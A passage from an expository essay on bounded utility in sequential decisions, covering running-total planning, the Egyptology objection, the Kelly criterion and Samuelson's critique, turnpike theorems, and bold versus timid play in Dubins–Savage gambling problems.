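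These are calculations from calibrated models. For evidence from behaviour, Bommier cites a study by Warner and Pleeter of US servicemen who chose between a lump sum and a pension. Those with less education or lower incomes had higher discount rates, and the gap was much larger than the gap in death rates. That fits his theory, but poorer people may also need cash sooner, so the study is weak evidence about the shape of people's utility functions.

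### How past rewards change present choices

If a bounded function applies to the total of an agent's rewards, the agent usually has to take into account the rewards it has already received. An agent that adds up separate rewards can ignore past ones, because they add the same constant to every option.

Suppose an agent's utility is g(x) = x/(1 + x), where x is its lifetime total reward, and it can choose a sure reward of 1 or an even chance of 3 or nothing. An agent with nothing so far gets a utility of 0.5 from the sure reward and an expected utility of 0.375 from the gamble, so it takes the sure reward. If it already has 9, the sure reward brings its utility to 10/11, or 0.9091. The gamble leaves it with 12 or 9, for an expected utility of 0.9115, so it gambles. The preference switches at a past total of 2.

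So an agent close to its upper bound need not be cautious. This function is nearly straight between 9 and 12, so over that range the agent cares mainly about the average reward. The differences in utility are small there, but only their relative sizes affect the choice.

Past rewards can make an agent more patient or less. The following table shows the weight of the second period under three bounded functions, for the earlier example of an agent with a 0.9 chance of a second period and a reward of 1 in each period.

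| Function of the total | Weight with nothing so far | Weight with 7 already |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| x/(1 + x) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 1 − (1 − x/10)² up to 10, then 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The third agent reaches its maximum at a total of 10 and becomes less patient as it approaches that total. The second agent never reaches its maximum, and its past rewards make it more patient. An agent nearer its bound therefore has a shorter horizon only in some cases. With the exponential function, large future rewards shorten the horizon, but large past rewards have no effect on it.

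The reason is the same as for the agent with exponential utility for its winnings. A past total of w only multiplies the utility of later rewards by e^(−w) and shifts it by a constant, which leaves every choice unchanged. No other smooth, bounded, increasing function makes past rewards irrelevant. To do so, adding w to the total must multiply the slope of g by a factor that doesn't depend on the starting total. The slope must then shrink by a fixed proportion with each unit, which makes g exponential. If negative rewards can lower the total without limit, even the exponential function is unbounded below, so no bounded function makes past rewards irrelevant.

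### Planning with a running total

Backward induction needs to know what a state is worth, and that now seems to depend on the whole past. The exponential function avoids the problem. Its distance from the upper bound is e^(−total), and each reward r multiplies that distance by e^(−r). The agent therefore needs only one number for each state, the smallest expected shortfall D it can achieve from there on:

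D(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · e^(−r) · D(s′),

where r is the reward for the step and D is 1 once the process has ended. For Ruth's courier job with a 0.9 chance of surviving each year, this becomes D = e^(−0.6) · (0.1 + 0.9D), so D is 0.11 and her expected utility is the 0.89 given above.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how to plan with constant risk sensitivity. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Their agent maximises its certain equivalent, the sure reward it finds as good as the uncertain ones it faces. They solve problems of finite length by working backwards. For endless problems, they repeatedly improve a policy until they find the stationary policy (one that doesn't change over time) with the highest certain equivalent per period.

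*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* combines exponential utility with a preference about time, and shows that the best policy over an infinite horizon may not be stationary, meaning that it may change as time passes. Discounting inside the total can have this effect. Suppose an agent applies 1 − e^(−x) to a total in which each reward is discounted by 0.9 per period. At the start it prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 3 or nothing. After seven periods the same payments add less than half as much to the total. The curve is closer to straight over this smaller range, so the agent prefers the gamble.

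For other functions, the agent can add its running total w to the description of the state. The value of being in state s with total w is then

v(s, w) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, w + r),

and when the process ends, v is simply g(w). Past rewards still matter, but the agent needs to remember only their sum.

Suppose g(x) = x/(1 + x) and the agent's past total is 1. If it chooses only once, it takes the sure 1, which has an expected utility of 0.667, compared with 0.65 for the gamble. If it will face the same choice twice, taking the sure reward first raises its total to 2 and leads to an expected utility of 0.75. If it gambles first and wins, its total is 4, and it would gamble again for an expected utility of 0.8375. If it loses, its total stays at 1, and it would take the sure reward for 0.667. These average 0.752, which is more than 0.75, so it gambles first. The agent looks ahead even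 though its utility is bounded, because the second choice lets it adjust to the result of the first.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this running total the "stock". They credit David Kreps with outlining a similar quantity in 1977, and Bäuerle and Ott with introducing it in 2011 to control the risk of very bad results. The method of Ávila Pires and colleagues stores the probability distribution of future totals for each combination of state and stock, and picks the action that leads to the best distribution. If a problem has a last period and no discounting, the method can maximise the expected value of any function of the total. They cite work by Marthe and colleagues showing that, without the stock, the same kind of planning handles only exponential utilities.

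They also built a learning agent on these principles. After a single round of training, it could reach various target scores in the video game Pong, with the target set through the stock.

With discounting, the method's guarantee holds only if multiplying all totals by γ never changes which of two lotteries the agent prefers. No bounded function that keeps increasing can meet this condition, because multiplying a total by γ would have to shrink its utility, measured from that of a total of 0, by a fixed proportion. Repeatedly dividing the total by γ would then make the utility grow without limit. In a problem with a last period, the agent can still plan by also recording how many periods have passed.

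Ávila Pires and colleagues show how planning can fail in an endless problem when a bounded utility function has a jump. Their agent has a utility of 1 if its discounted total reward is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Each period, it can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Stopping next period is exactly as good as stopping now, so the agent may keep planning to stop next period and never collect the reward.

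### The Egyptology objection

It may seem reasonable for an agent's past to affect its choices, just as a person's wealth affects which risks they can sensibly take. This dependence on the past looks stranger when the total includes everyone's welfare, as it does in many moral theories.

Philosophers first raised the problem against the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, traces the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984. Choices can also depend on past welfare under a bounded function of total welfare. With g(x) = x/(1 + x), an altruist choosing between a sure benefit of 1 and an even chance of 3 would take the sure benefit if past welfare were 0 and the gamble if it were 9. Past welfare also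 affects which long shots she accepts. If past welfare is w, no prize is large enough to justify giving up the sure benefit when the probability of winning is below 1/(w + 2). This threshold is one half when w is 0 and falls to one in a thousand when w is 998.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. If wonderful things in remote galaxies had already brought the world close to its upper bound, helping these people would add only a trivial amount of value. A defender of bounded utility can reply that reducing the value of every option by the same factor doesn't change any choice. With the exponential function, happy lives in those galaxies would reduce the value of everything an altruist could do in the same proportion, so she would help the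 people in poverty with or without them.

Beckstead and Thomas have a second case that this reply doesn't cover. Suppose some unknown fact has a probability of 0.5 and, if it holds, 10 units of welfare exist in another galaxy. We can't affect them. Option B creates 10 units here in a different situation, which has a probability of 0.0001. Option C creates N units here if the unknown fact holds, where N can be as large as we like.

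| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.0001 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 + N | 0 | 0 |

With g(x) = 1 − e^(−x), option B adds about 0.0001 to expected utility. Option C adds at most 0.5 × e^(−10), or about 0.00002, however large N is. The altruist therefore chooses B, although C would create more welfare and is 5,000 times as likely to succeed. If she learned that the other galaxy was empty, C would add almost 0.5 and she would choose it. With 28 units instead of 10, she could prefer B even if its probability were a trillionth of C's.

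Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest dependence of this kind may be acceptable, even though it violates separability, the principle that unaffected parts of the world shouldn't change our choices. They object to extreme violations.

Another reply is that no plausible theory can satisfy the principle in full. As Wilkinson explains, Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed that the principle conflicts with stochastic dominance if "better than" is transitive. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

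A game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. An agent can choose to play it only if a coin lands heads or only if the coin lands tails, and the two options are equally good. Now suppose that, whichever option the agent chooses, a distant event adds the same payment as the heads option would, in the same circumstances. With the heads option, the total is then nothing on tails and double the game's payment on heads, which gives 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. With the tails option, the chances are the same except that the 1/2 chance of nothing becomes a 1/2 chance of 2, so the tails option is now better. This argument doesn't assume a bound on utility.

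That is a good reason to reject the full principle, but the example needs infinitely many possible prizes, whereas Beckstead and Thomas's case needs only a few. Wilkinson proposes a weaker principle, on which distant events mustn't affect our choices if they are probabilistically independent of what we can bring about. What happened in ancient Egypt is usually independent of that. In the table, however, the welfare in the other galaxy exists if and only if C succeeds, so the weaker principle doesn't apply.

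An altruist with the exponential function satisfies the weaker principle if total welfare can never fall below 0, because a background amount that is independent of her options multiplies every option's expected shortfall by the same number. Wilkinson argues that the weaker principle and stochastic dominance together rule out every bounded function, but his proof uses background distributions with no lower limit, so it assumes that the world might contain any amount of net suffering. If it might, the exponential function has no lower bound, and the altruist has to give up either the bound or the principle.

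She could also leave out the past and apply g only to welfare from today on, but then she restarts the total each time she chooses. With g(x) = x/(1 + x), she might plan to take the gamble if the first year goes well and brings a total of 9. After that year, she counts from 0 again and takes the sure benefit instead, which violates dynamic consistency.

A discounted sum of capped rewards is also bounded, and the welfare of people in ancient Egypt adds only a constant to it, so an altruist who uses such a sum can ignore the past without changing her plans. But if the cap applies to the total welfare of everyone alive in a period, people in distant galaxies can still bring that period's reward close to the cap, and she has to discount the welfare of future people.

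## When is it optimal to choose one period at a time?

An investor who cares only about final wealth can treat every period as the last if utility is logarithmic or a power of wealth and returns in different periods are independent. None of these functions is bounded both above and below. If utility is bounded in both directions, the number of periods left can change what the investor should do now.

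### Investors who need not look ahead

Suppose Ruth starts with a wealth of 1 and can repeatedly bet any part of her current wealth on a coin that lands in her favour with probability 0.6. Each bet wins or loses her the amount she stakes. She spends nothing until the last bet is over, and her utility depends only on her wealth W at that point.

Let her utility be −1/W. If only one bet is left and she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, her expected utility is

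−(1/W) · [0.6/(1 + f) + 0.4/(1 − f)].

Ruth's current wealth only multiplies the bracket, so the best fraction to stake doesn't depend on it. The bracket is smallest when f is about 0.101, where it equals 0.9899. Just before the last bet, a wealth of W is therefore worth −0.9899/W to her. This is a positive multiple of −1/W, so it ranks bets the same way, and she should again stake 10.1% at the second-last bet. Each earlier bet only adds another factor of 0.9899, so she should stake 10.1% of her wealth every time, however many bets remain.

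The same argument works for any utility of the form W^q/q, where q is below 1 and not 0. Setting q = −1 gives −1/W, and q = ½ gives twice the square root of W. With logarithmic utility, each remaining bet adds a constant to expected utility instead of multiplying it by a constant. Tesfatsion (1980), in *Global and Approximate Global Optimality of Myopic Economic Decisions*, gives a general condition that covers both cases. One-period choice is optimal over the whole problem if the best expected utility next period is always a positive multiple of this period's utility plus a constant. She credits Jan Mossin (1968) and Nils Hakansson (1971) with finding which utility functions have this property for an investor who cares about final wealth.

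Paul Samuelson reached a similar result in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection by Dynamic Stochastic Programming* (1969) for an investor who also spends while investing. It conflicts with the common advice that people investing for longer should hold more shares. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* recounts how a colleague of Samuelson's turned down a favourable bet but said he would take a hundred of them. Samuelson replied that many bets are no safer than one, because they carry a small chance of a much larger loss.

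The following table shows what happens after 100 bets under three stakes, each of which is the best for one of the utility functions.

| Stake | Median wealth | Expected ln W | Expected √W | Expected −1/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 4.5 | 1.51 | 2.41 | −0.36 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 2.01 | 4.45 | −1 |
| 38.5% | 1.1 | 0.11 | 7.11 | −2,994 |

All three investors solve a one-period problem, but none has short-sighted preferences. Each gets the highest possible expected utility of wealth a hundred bets later. They stake different amounts because their attitudes to risk differ.

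Independence matters for power utility. Suppose winning the first bet brings Ruth twenty more on the same terms, while losing it ends the series. With utility −1/W, she should now stake only 5.1% on the first bet, because a loss would also end her chances to recover. With logarithmic utility she should still stake 20%, because the twenty further bets would add the same amount to her expected utility whatever her wealth. Hakansson showed that logarithmic investors can choose one period at a time even when returns are dependent.

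### Where the bounds lie

If wealth can be any positive amount, these functions have the following bounds.

| Utility | Bounded above? | Bounded below? |
|---|---|---|
| W^q/q with q between 0 and 1, such as 2√W | No | Yes, by 0 |
| ln W | No | No |
| W^q/q with q below 0, such as −1/W | Yes, by 0 | No |
| 1 − e^(−W) | Yes, by 1 | Yes, by 0 |

Choosing one period at a time can be exactly optimal at any horizon even if the utility function has an upper bound. But a power function with an upper bound has no lower bound, so an investor with such a function treats losing everything as infinitely bad.

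Mossin's result also covers the exponential function in the last row, but the function loses its lower bound if Ruth can always follow the one-period rule. Her best stake is a fixed amount of about 0.203, however rich she is. Each bet multiplies her expected distance from the upper bound by 0.98, so she can again ignore the bets still to come. But if she loses four times in a row, she has only 0.189 left and can't cover the stake. To keep following the rule, she would have to be able to go into debt without limit, and the function would then have no lower bound. If she can't go into debt, the function keeps both bounds, but the rule is no longer exactly optimal at every horizon.

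Tesfatsion proves that when wealth earns safe interest between bets, an investor with exponential utility should value each period's wealth at what it will have grown to by the end. At 2% interest per period, a gain or loss made 35 periods before the end roughly doubles by then, so Ruth should stake half as much as she would without interest, about 0.101. She needs to know how many periods remain, but nothing about her later bets.

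### The Kelly rule

The 20% stake in the table comes from a rule John Kelly published in 1956, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth in each period. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that, for a bet that doubles or loses the stake, this means staking a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth when the probability p of winning is at least one half. With p = 0.6, that is 20%.

No one disputes that the Kelly rule is right for someone with logarithmic utility. Its supporters recommended it much more widely because, over enough bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who always stakes a different fraction. After n bets, the logarithm of wealth is the sum of n independent terms. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value, which the Kelly rule makes as large as possible. If Ruth stakes the Kelly fraction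 of 20% and a friend stakes 10.1% on the same coin tosses, Ruth has about a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and a 94% chance after 1,000.

Latane (1959) proposed an aim that suits the rule, which is to maximise the probability of ending up with at least as much wealth as any other strategy would bring. He conceded in a footnote that for some utility functions, no amount of repetition justifies choosing the strategy that is almost sure to bring the most wealth.

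Harry Markowitz defended the rule in *Investment for the Long Run*, which first appeared in 1976. Ziemba (2016) sets out Markowitz's argument in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. With probability 1, a Kelly investor eventually becomes richer than someone who keeps rebalancing to a portfolio with a lower expected logarithm, and stays richer forever. Markowitz thought it natural to say that the Kelly portfolio "does better" in the long run, though he accepted that this need not make it the right portfolio for an investor with a finite life who will soon need the money.

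### Samuelson's reply

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, granted that the Kelly investor is virtually certain to end up with more wealth, and so more utility. He denied that this makes the strategy optimal for utility functions other than the logarithm. If utility is W^q/q, where W is wealth and q is not 0, the Kelly stake is suboptimal at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation to the optimal stake. This is also true when q is negative and utility is therefore bounded above.

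Ruth's bet shows how this can happen. With utility −1/W and a stake of 20%, each bet multiplies her expected utility by

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

Her expected utility therefore stays at −1 forever, even though her wealth almost surely grows without limit, so she values following the Kelly rule no more than refusing to bet. If she instead bets 10.1% of her wealth each time, her expected utility rises to −0.36 after 100 bets, which is as good to her as a certain wealth of 2.76.

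This happens because expected utility gives weight to rare disasters. If Ruth wins only 50 of 100 bets at the Kelly stake, she ends with wealth of 0.13. She has about a 3% chance of winning 50 or fewer, but those cases contribute 54% of the expected value of 1/W. More bets make such runs less likely but the losses in them worse, and at the Kelly stake the two effects cancel exactly.

They cancel for any Kelly portfolio that keeps part of its wealth in cash at zero interest. Let R be the factor by which wealth is multiplied in one period. At the Kelly stake, moving a little money from the bet into cash leaves the expected logarithm of wealth unchanged, so the expected value of 1/R is 1.

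Samuelson made the same point in letters to Ziemba, using an investment that returns either $4 or $0.25 for each dollar, with equal probability. He imagined that Tom, whose utility is √W, invests everything, Dick, who follows the Kelly rule, invests half, and Harriet, whose utility is −1/W, invests two ninths. If Dick persuades Harriet to copy him, the harm to her is the same as if she threw away 10% of her wealth each period. This harm compounds, so after ten periods it is equivalent to losing about 65% of her wealth.

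In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a later paper written in words of one syllable, Samuelson again conceded that the Kelly investor will beat him with probability approaching one, and again declined to follow the rule because his tastes for risk were different. The disagreement is partly about whether a high probability of being ahead is worth pursuing for its own sake. Expected-utility theory gives it no special importance, because it also matters how far ahead or behind Ruth is.

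### Two attempts to rescue the rule

Merton and Samuelson (1972), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, objected to using the central limit theorem to justify the Kelly rule or something close to it. After many independent bets, the logarithm of wealth is nearly normally distributed, so wealth is nearly log-normal. If an investor could use the log-normal distribution in place of the true one, only the mean and variance of the logarithm would matter. Merton and Samuelson argued that this confuses two limits. A distribution can approach the log-normal while the expected utility calculated from the log-normal moves further from its true value.

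We can check this with Ruth's bet at the Kelly stake. The log-normal approximation gives an expected utility of about −0.96 after 100 bets, −0.67 after 1,000 and −0.02 after 10,000, while the true value is −1 in every case. The approximation is good for ordinary results, but the expected value of 1/W depends on extremely bad results, for which it is poor.

Markowitz suggested making an investor's utility depend on the growth rate achieved. If this utility function stays the same as the number of bets varies, the Kelly rule is asymptotically optimal. Suppose Ruth's utility is −1/G, where G is her average growth factor per bet. After n bets, G is W^(1/n), so her utility of final wealth W is −W^(−1/n). She should stake 10.1% if there is one bet, 13.4% if there are two, and 19.8% if there are a hundred.

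This works mathematically, but it makes Ruth's attitude to final wealth depend on how many bets she took to get there. Ending with 2 rather than 1 matters as much to her as ending with 1 rather than ⅔ if there is one bet, but about 1.7 times as much if there are a hundred. Samuelson called the criterion of average compound return arbitrary, and it is hard to see why someone who will spend the money should accept it. It might suit a fund manager whose clients judge her by annual growth.

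### When utility is bounded on both sides

The argument so far leaves open whether the Kelly rule could be right for an investor whose utility also has a lower bound. For such an investor no loss is infinitely bad, so rare disasters can't cancel out the effect of almost certain growth.

Samuelson also considered utility that is bounded above and finite at zero wealth. In this case, no uniform strategy, in which the investor stakes the same fraction of her wealth every time, can be optimal. The Kelly stake may be the best of the uniform strategies, but infinitely many others reach the same level of utility in the limit. The optimal strategy varies with wealth, and it is usually riskier than the Kelly strategy when the investor is poor and safer when she is rich.

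If Ruth's utility function is W/(1 + W), which lies between 0 and 1, her best stake on a single bet is 0.101 × (1 + W), provided she has that much. That is 61% of her wealth if she has 0.2, 20.2% if she has 1, and 11% if she has 10, which is the pattern Samuelson described.

If she starts with 1, she can use this rule for up to six bets without looking ahead. Her distance from the upper bound is 1/(1 + W), and each bet multiplies the expected value of that distance by 0.9899, just as for −1/W. But after six losses she has only 0.056 left, less than the 0.107 she would have to stake next under the rule. With seven or more bets to come, she may need to hold something back so that she can keep betting after a bad run. Her best first stake falls to about 15% of her wealth if there are 100 bets and about 11% if there are 1,000.

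So Ruth still takes the future into account when her utility has both bounds. The more bets she has ahead of her, the less she should risk on the first. If she has a thousand bets left, she will almost certainly end up close to the upper bound unless she loses nearly everything along the way, so avoiding that loss becomes her main concern.

Tesfatsion gives an upper limit on what an investor can lose by choosing one period at a time when doing so isn't exactly optimal. If doing well now always goes with better prospects later, the loss is at most proportional to the variance of the current period's utility. The limit also depends on how far the relation between current utility and final expected utility departs from a straight line. An investor who faces only small risks in each period may therefore gain little from looking ahead.

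Goldman (1974), in *A negative report on the `near optimality' of the max-expected-log policy*, rejected the idea that the Kelly rule is nearly optimal for bounded utilities over long periods. Whether it is depends on what "nearly" means. With the function W/(1 + W), any fixed stake up to about 38.9% makes Ruth's wealth grow in the long run, so her expected utility approaches 1. The difference in expected utility between the Kelly stake and the best strategy therefore shrinks to zero, but the same is true for a stake of 1% or 35%, so this is no reason to prefer the Kelly stake to those.

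The strategies differ in how fast they approach the bound. After 1,000 bets, Ruth's expected utility is about 0.0011 below the bound with the Kelly stake and 0.00004 below it with a constant stake of 10.1%. Both gaps are tiny, but the first is about thirty times the second. With the smaller 10.1% stake, Ruth needs about 650 bets to reach the expected utility that the Kelly stake gives her after 1,000.

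### Ziemba's defence

Ziemba, who has used the Kelly rule to bet on horses and trade futures, accepts that Samuelson's objections are theoretically correct. He agrees that the rule maximises expected utility only for logarithmic utility, and that no strategy maximises it for every utility function. But he says this doesn't make the rule less useful in practice for people who want high long-run growth and can tolerate large losses along the way.

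His own simulation shows how large they can be. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets at different odds, each with an expected profit of 14%. Over 1,000 runs, the Kelly bettor ended with a median of $17,269. He finished above $100,000 in 166 runs, but with only $18 in the worst. A bettor who staked half as much had a median of $8,043 and finished above $100,000 only once, but her worst result was $145. She made a profit in 954 runs, compared with 870 for the Kelly bettor.

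An investor with utility −1/W would choose roughly the half-Kelly strategy, and exactly half-Kelly if returns are log-normal. Ziemba agrees with Samuelson that half-Kelly offers much more security in exchange for lower growth, and to that extent they disagree less in practice than in theory. Someone who follows half-Kelly because full Kelly feels too dangerous is behaving as if her utility were bounded above and unbounded below.

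Even investors who want the highest long-run growth may have to wait a long time for it. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the rule can dominate other strategies after a moderate number of bets when risk is low, but that the long run "can be quite long" in risky situations. Ruth would need about 2,100 bets to have a 99% chance of being ahead of the friend who stakes 10.1%.

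*The maximum geometric mean criterion* (Levy, 2025) supports Markowitz's position for long but finite horizons. Portfolio theorists measure caution by relative risk aversion, −W·u″(W)/u′(W), which is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/W. In Levy's data on stocks and bonds, the Kelly portfolio matches the best one-period portfolio for any constant relative risk aversion below 1.7. For more cautious investors, the Kelly portfolio dominates their one-period portfolios at horizons of 12 to 15 years or more.

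By "dominates", Levy means a weakened form of stochastic dominance that counts only preferences considered economically relevant. An investor with utility −1/W still gets a higher expected utility from her own portfolio, by definition. The conclusion can apply to her only if we treat her preferences as irrelevant at long horizons, and Samuelson had no reason to accept that.

### Turnpike theorems

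As the number of bets grew, Ruth's first stake with utility W/(1 + W) fell towards 10.1%, the stake she would choose with utility −1/W. Economists call such results turnpike theorems. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment Model* (2014) states the general idea that if a utility function behaves like a power function at high levels of wealth, the strategy that is optimal for the power function is also approximately optimal at the start, provided the horizon is long enough.

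When an investor's horizon is distant, what she does now depends mainly on the shape of her utility function at high wealth. One reason is interest. At 2% a year, a payment of 1 in a hundred years costs only 0.14 today, so she can secure a modest final wealth with little of her money and use the rest to pursue much larger amounts.

The conditions differ between theorems. Hakansson's 1974 theorem covers any utility function that, for some constant a and some q below 1, lies between (W − a)^q/q and (W + a)^q/q whenever W is at least a. Huberman and Ross (1983), in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions*, show that the investment policy converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if relative risk aversion converges as wealth increases. The "if" part has important qualifications.

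*Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (2011) requires a utility function that is strictly increasing and strictly concave. Marginal utility, the slope of this function, must be continuous and infinite at zero wealth, and must approach zero as wealth grows. At high wealth, it must also become similar to the marginal utility of a power or logarithmic function. Together with conditions on how wealth grows, these requirements make optimal portfolios converge to those of an investor with that power or logarithmic utility.

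Functions with bounds on both sides can satisfy these conditions. W/(1 + W) differs from −1/(1 + W) only by a constant, so it meets Hakansson's condition with q = −1 and a = 1. Its relative risk aversion is 2W/(1 + W), which approaches 2 as W grows. However, its slope at zero is 1, so it fails the condition that the slope there be infinite. √W/(1 + √W) also lies between 0 and 1, but its slope at zero is infinite, and at high wealth it behaves like a power function with q = −½. With a distant horizon, an investor with this function should stake about 13.4% on Ruth's bet.

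Other bounded functions fall outside the theorems. The relative risk aversion of 1 − e^(−W) is W, which grows without limit, so no power function resembles it at high wealth. A function that reaches its maximum at a finite wealth, such as that of a gambler who only wants to reach a fixed target, isn't strictly increasing. Whether a distant horizon will simplify an investor's early choices therefore depends on how her utility approaches its upper bound, not just on whether it has two bounds.

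When the theorems do apply, very different long-run goals can lead to similar early choices. *Higher Return, Lower Risk* (1982) reports that when many periods remain, only a small set of one-period utility functions is relevant for a wide range of goals, from risk neutrality to infinite risk aversion. The paper used these functions to build portfolios of US stocks and bonds for 1936 to 1978.

But convergence can be slow. If Ruth bets once a month, the thousand bets that bring her first stake down to about 11% take 83 years. Dybvig, Rogers and Back (1999), in *Portfolio Turnpikes*, prove a theorem that depends on the discounting of future cash flows and doesn't require independent returns, but they warn that convergence is often too slow to be relevant. Yamamichi (2025), in *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models*, attributes the speed to how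 quickly the price of a bond that makes a single payment at the horizon falls as the horizon gets longer, and how quickly the investor's utility comes to resemble a power function as wealth rises.

Convergence may also fail if the investor spends money along the way. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) models an investor with one utility function for consumption and another for final wealth. For some combinations of the two, the amount she should invest converges exponentially fast to a fixed proportion of her wealth. For others, the proportion settles into a pattern that still depends on how rich she is, however distant the horizon.

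## How does an agent act when it may stop at any time and only the final state counts?

The same bounded utility function can lead such an agent to take one large risk or hundreds of small ones, depending on the odds. If waiting always leads to something better, the agent may have no best plan, although some plans come as close as it likes to the best conceivable result.

### Fortunes, gambles and stopping

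In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), the mathematician Lester Dubins and the statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory of gambling from a set of fortunes, a bounded utility function that assigns a number to each fortune, and the gambles available at each fortune. A fortune is a state, not necessarily an amount of money. A gamble is a lottery over the fortunes the gambler might have next.

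In *Invariant Gambling Problems and Markov Decision Processes*, Dubins, Maitra and Sudderth call a problem leavable if the gambler may stop at any time, and nonleavable if she has to play forever. In a leavable problem, a plan consists of a strategy, which specifies a gamble after every possible history, and a stop rule, which determines when she quits. The plan is worth the expected utility of her fortune when she stops, and her earlier fortunes don't count. The value of a fortune is the highest expected utility that plans starting from it can reach or approach.

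### One large bet or hundreds of small ones

Suppose Ruth has 50 units of money and needs 100 to buy a car. She can stake any whole number of units she has, and each bet wins or loses her the stake. Her utility is 1 if she stops with at least 100 units and 0 otherwise. The table gives her chance of success if she stakes everything once and if she stakes one unit at a time until she has 100 or nothing.

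| Chance of winning each bet | Stakes everything | Stakes one unit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0000000016 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9999999984 |

The last column comes from a formula in the work of Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*. Let p be the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. If p is not one half, a gambler who makes unit bets gets from i units to N before going broke with probability

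[1 − (q/p)^i] / [1 − (q/p)^N].

When p is 0.4 or 0.6, unit bets move Ruth's fortune by an average of 0.2 units per round. Her fortune has to move about 50 units, so this takes about 250 rounds on average. Her utility function is the same in every row, but she should make one bet when p is 0.4 and hundreds when p is 0.6.

Dubins and Savage called the best strategy for unfavourable odds bold play. The gambler bets everything when she has at most half her target, and otherwise bets exactly what she still needs. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) gives this stake as the smaller of f and 1 − f, for a target of 1 and a fortune f between 0 and 1. Timid play means betting one unit every time. Ross proves that timid play is best when the probability of winning each bet is at least one half. He also points out that each strategy is the worst at the odds where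 the other is best, provided the gambler never bets more than she needs.

A little bookkeeping explains why. Ruth ends with either 100 units or none, so her expected final fortune is 100 times her chance of success. At p = 0.4, each unit she stakes loses 0.2 units on average. If S is the total she can expect to stake before she finishes, her chance of success is therefore

(50 − 0.2S) / 100.

Suppose a gambler has $50, wants to reach $100, and wins each even-money bet with probability p = 0.4. If she plays until she reaches $100 or goes broke, her chance of success is 0.5 − 0.002S, where S is the expected total she stakes. If she stakes everything on one bet, S is 50 and her chance is 0.4. If she bets $1 at a time, S is almost 250 and her chance is almost zero. At p = 0.6 the formula becomes 0.5 + 0.002S, so her chance improves the more she stakes in total.

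To prove that timid play is best at favourable odds, Ross checks that Ruth can't gain by making one different bet and then returning to it. At p = 0.6, a unit bet leaves the expected value of (2/3)^fortune unchanged, while a bet of two units multiplies it by 1.17 and a bet of three by 1.53. Her chance of success under timid play is a positive affine transformation of 1 − (2/3)^fortune, so larger bets only lower it. This is an exponential function of money. Although Ruth's utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the target, she should treat her money on the way there as someone with exponential utility would. (If she could also stake fractions of a unit, the Kelly rule would take her to 100 with probability 1, because she would never go broke.)

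A myopic Ruth would do well in some of these cases and badly in others. With 50 units she stakes everything whatever the odds, since no smaller bet can bring her to 100 at once. That is the best choice when p is 0.4 and the worst when p is 0.6. With 25 units she sees no reason to bet, because every fortune she could have after one bet has a utility of 0. Bold play would give her a 0.16 chance of reaching 100 at p = 0.4, since she would need to win twice in a row.

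### When each bet costs time

The number of bets Ruth makes doesn't matter in these examples, but it does matter for a debtor described by Zhang et al. (2012). The debtor, Mr. G, has $20,000 and owes $100,000 to a loan shark, who will kill him at dawn unless he pays in full. He may gamble at the loan shark's casino, but every bet increases his debt by a fixed percentage. Without that increase, bold play is optimal if the odds are fair or worse.

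Shepp (2009) studies another version, in which the gambler's utility shrinks by a constant factor after every bet. Suppose Ruth's factor is 0.99. She again starts with 50 units and wins each bet with probability 0.6.

| Stake in every bet | Chance of reaching 100 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.594 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.666 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.736 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.631 |
| 1 | nearly 1 | 0.104 |

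The best of these stakes is now 10. Unit bets almost always succeed, but they take so long that most of the utility is lost by then.

Ruth could also earn the money. Ross considers a gambler who can work instead of betting and wants to reach her target in the shortest expected time. If p is below one half, she should always work. If she may work only when she is broke, she should play boldly the rest of the time.

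### Two ways to fall short

Dubins and Savage found a test for optimal plans that doesn't require comparing every plan with every other. Whatever Ruth does, the expected value of her fortune can't rise from one bet to the next, because the value already assumes the best possible play. Nor can the utility she stops with exceed the value of the fortune at which she stops. Therefore

value at the start ≥ expected value in the long run ≥ expected utility she gets.

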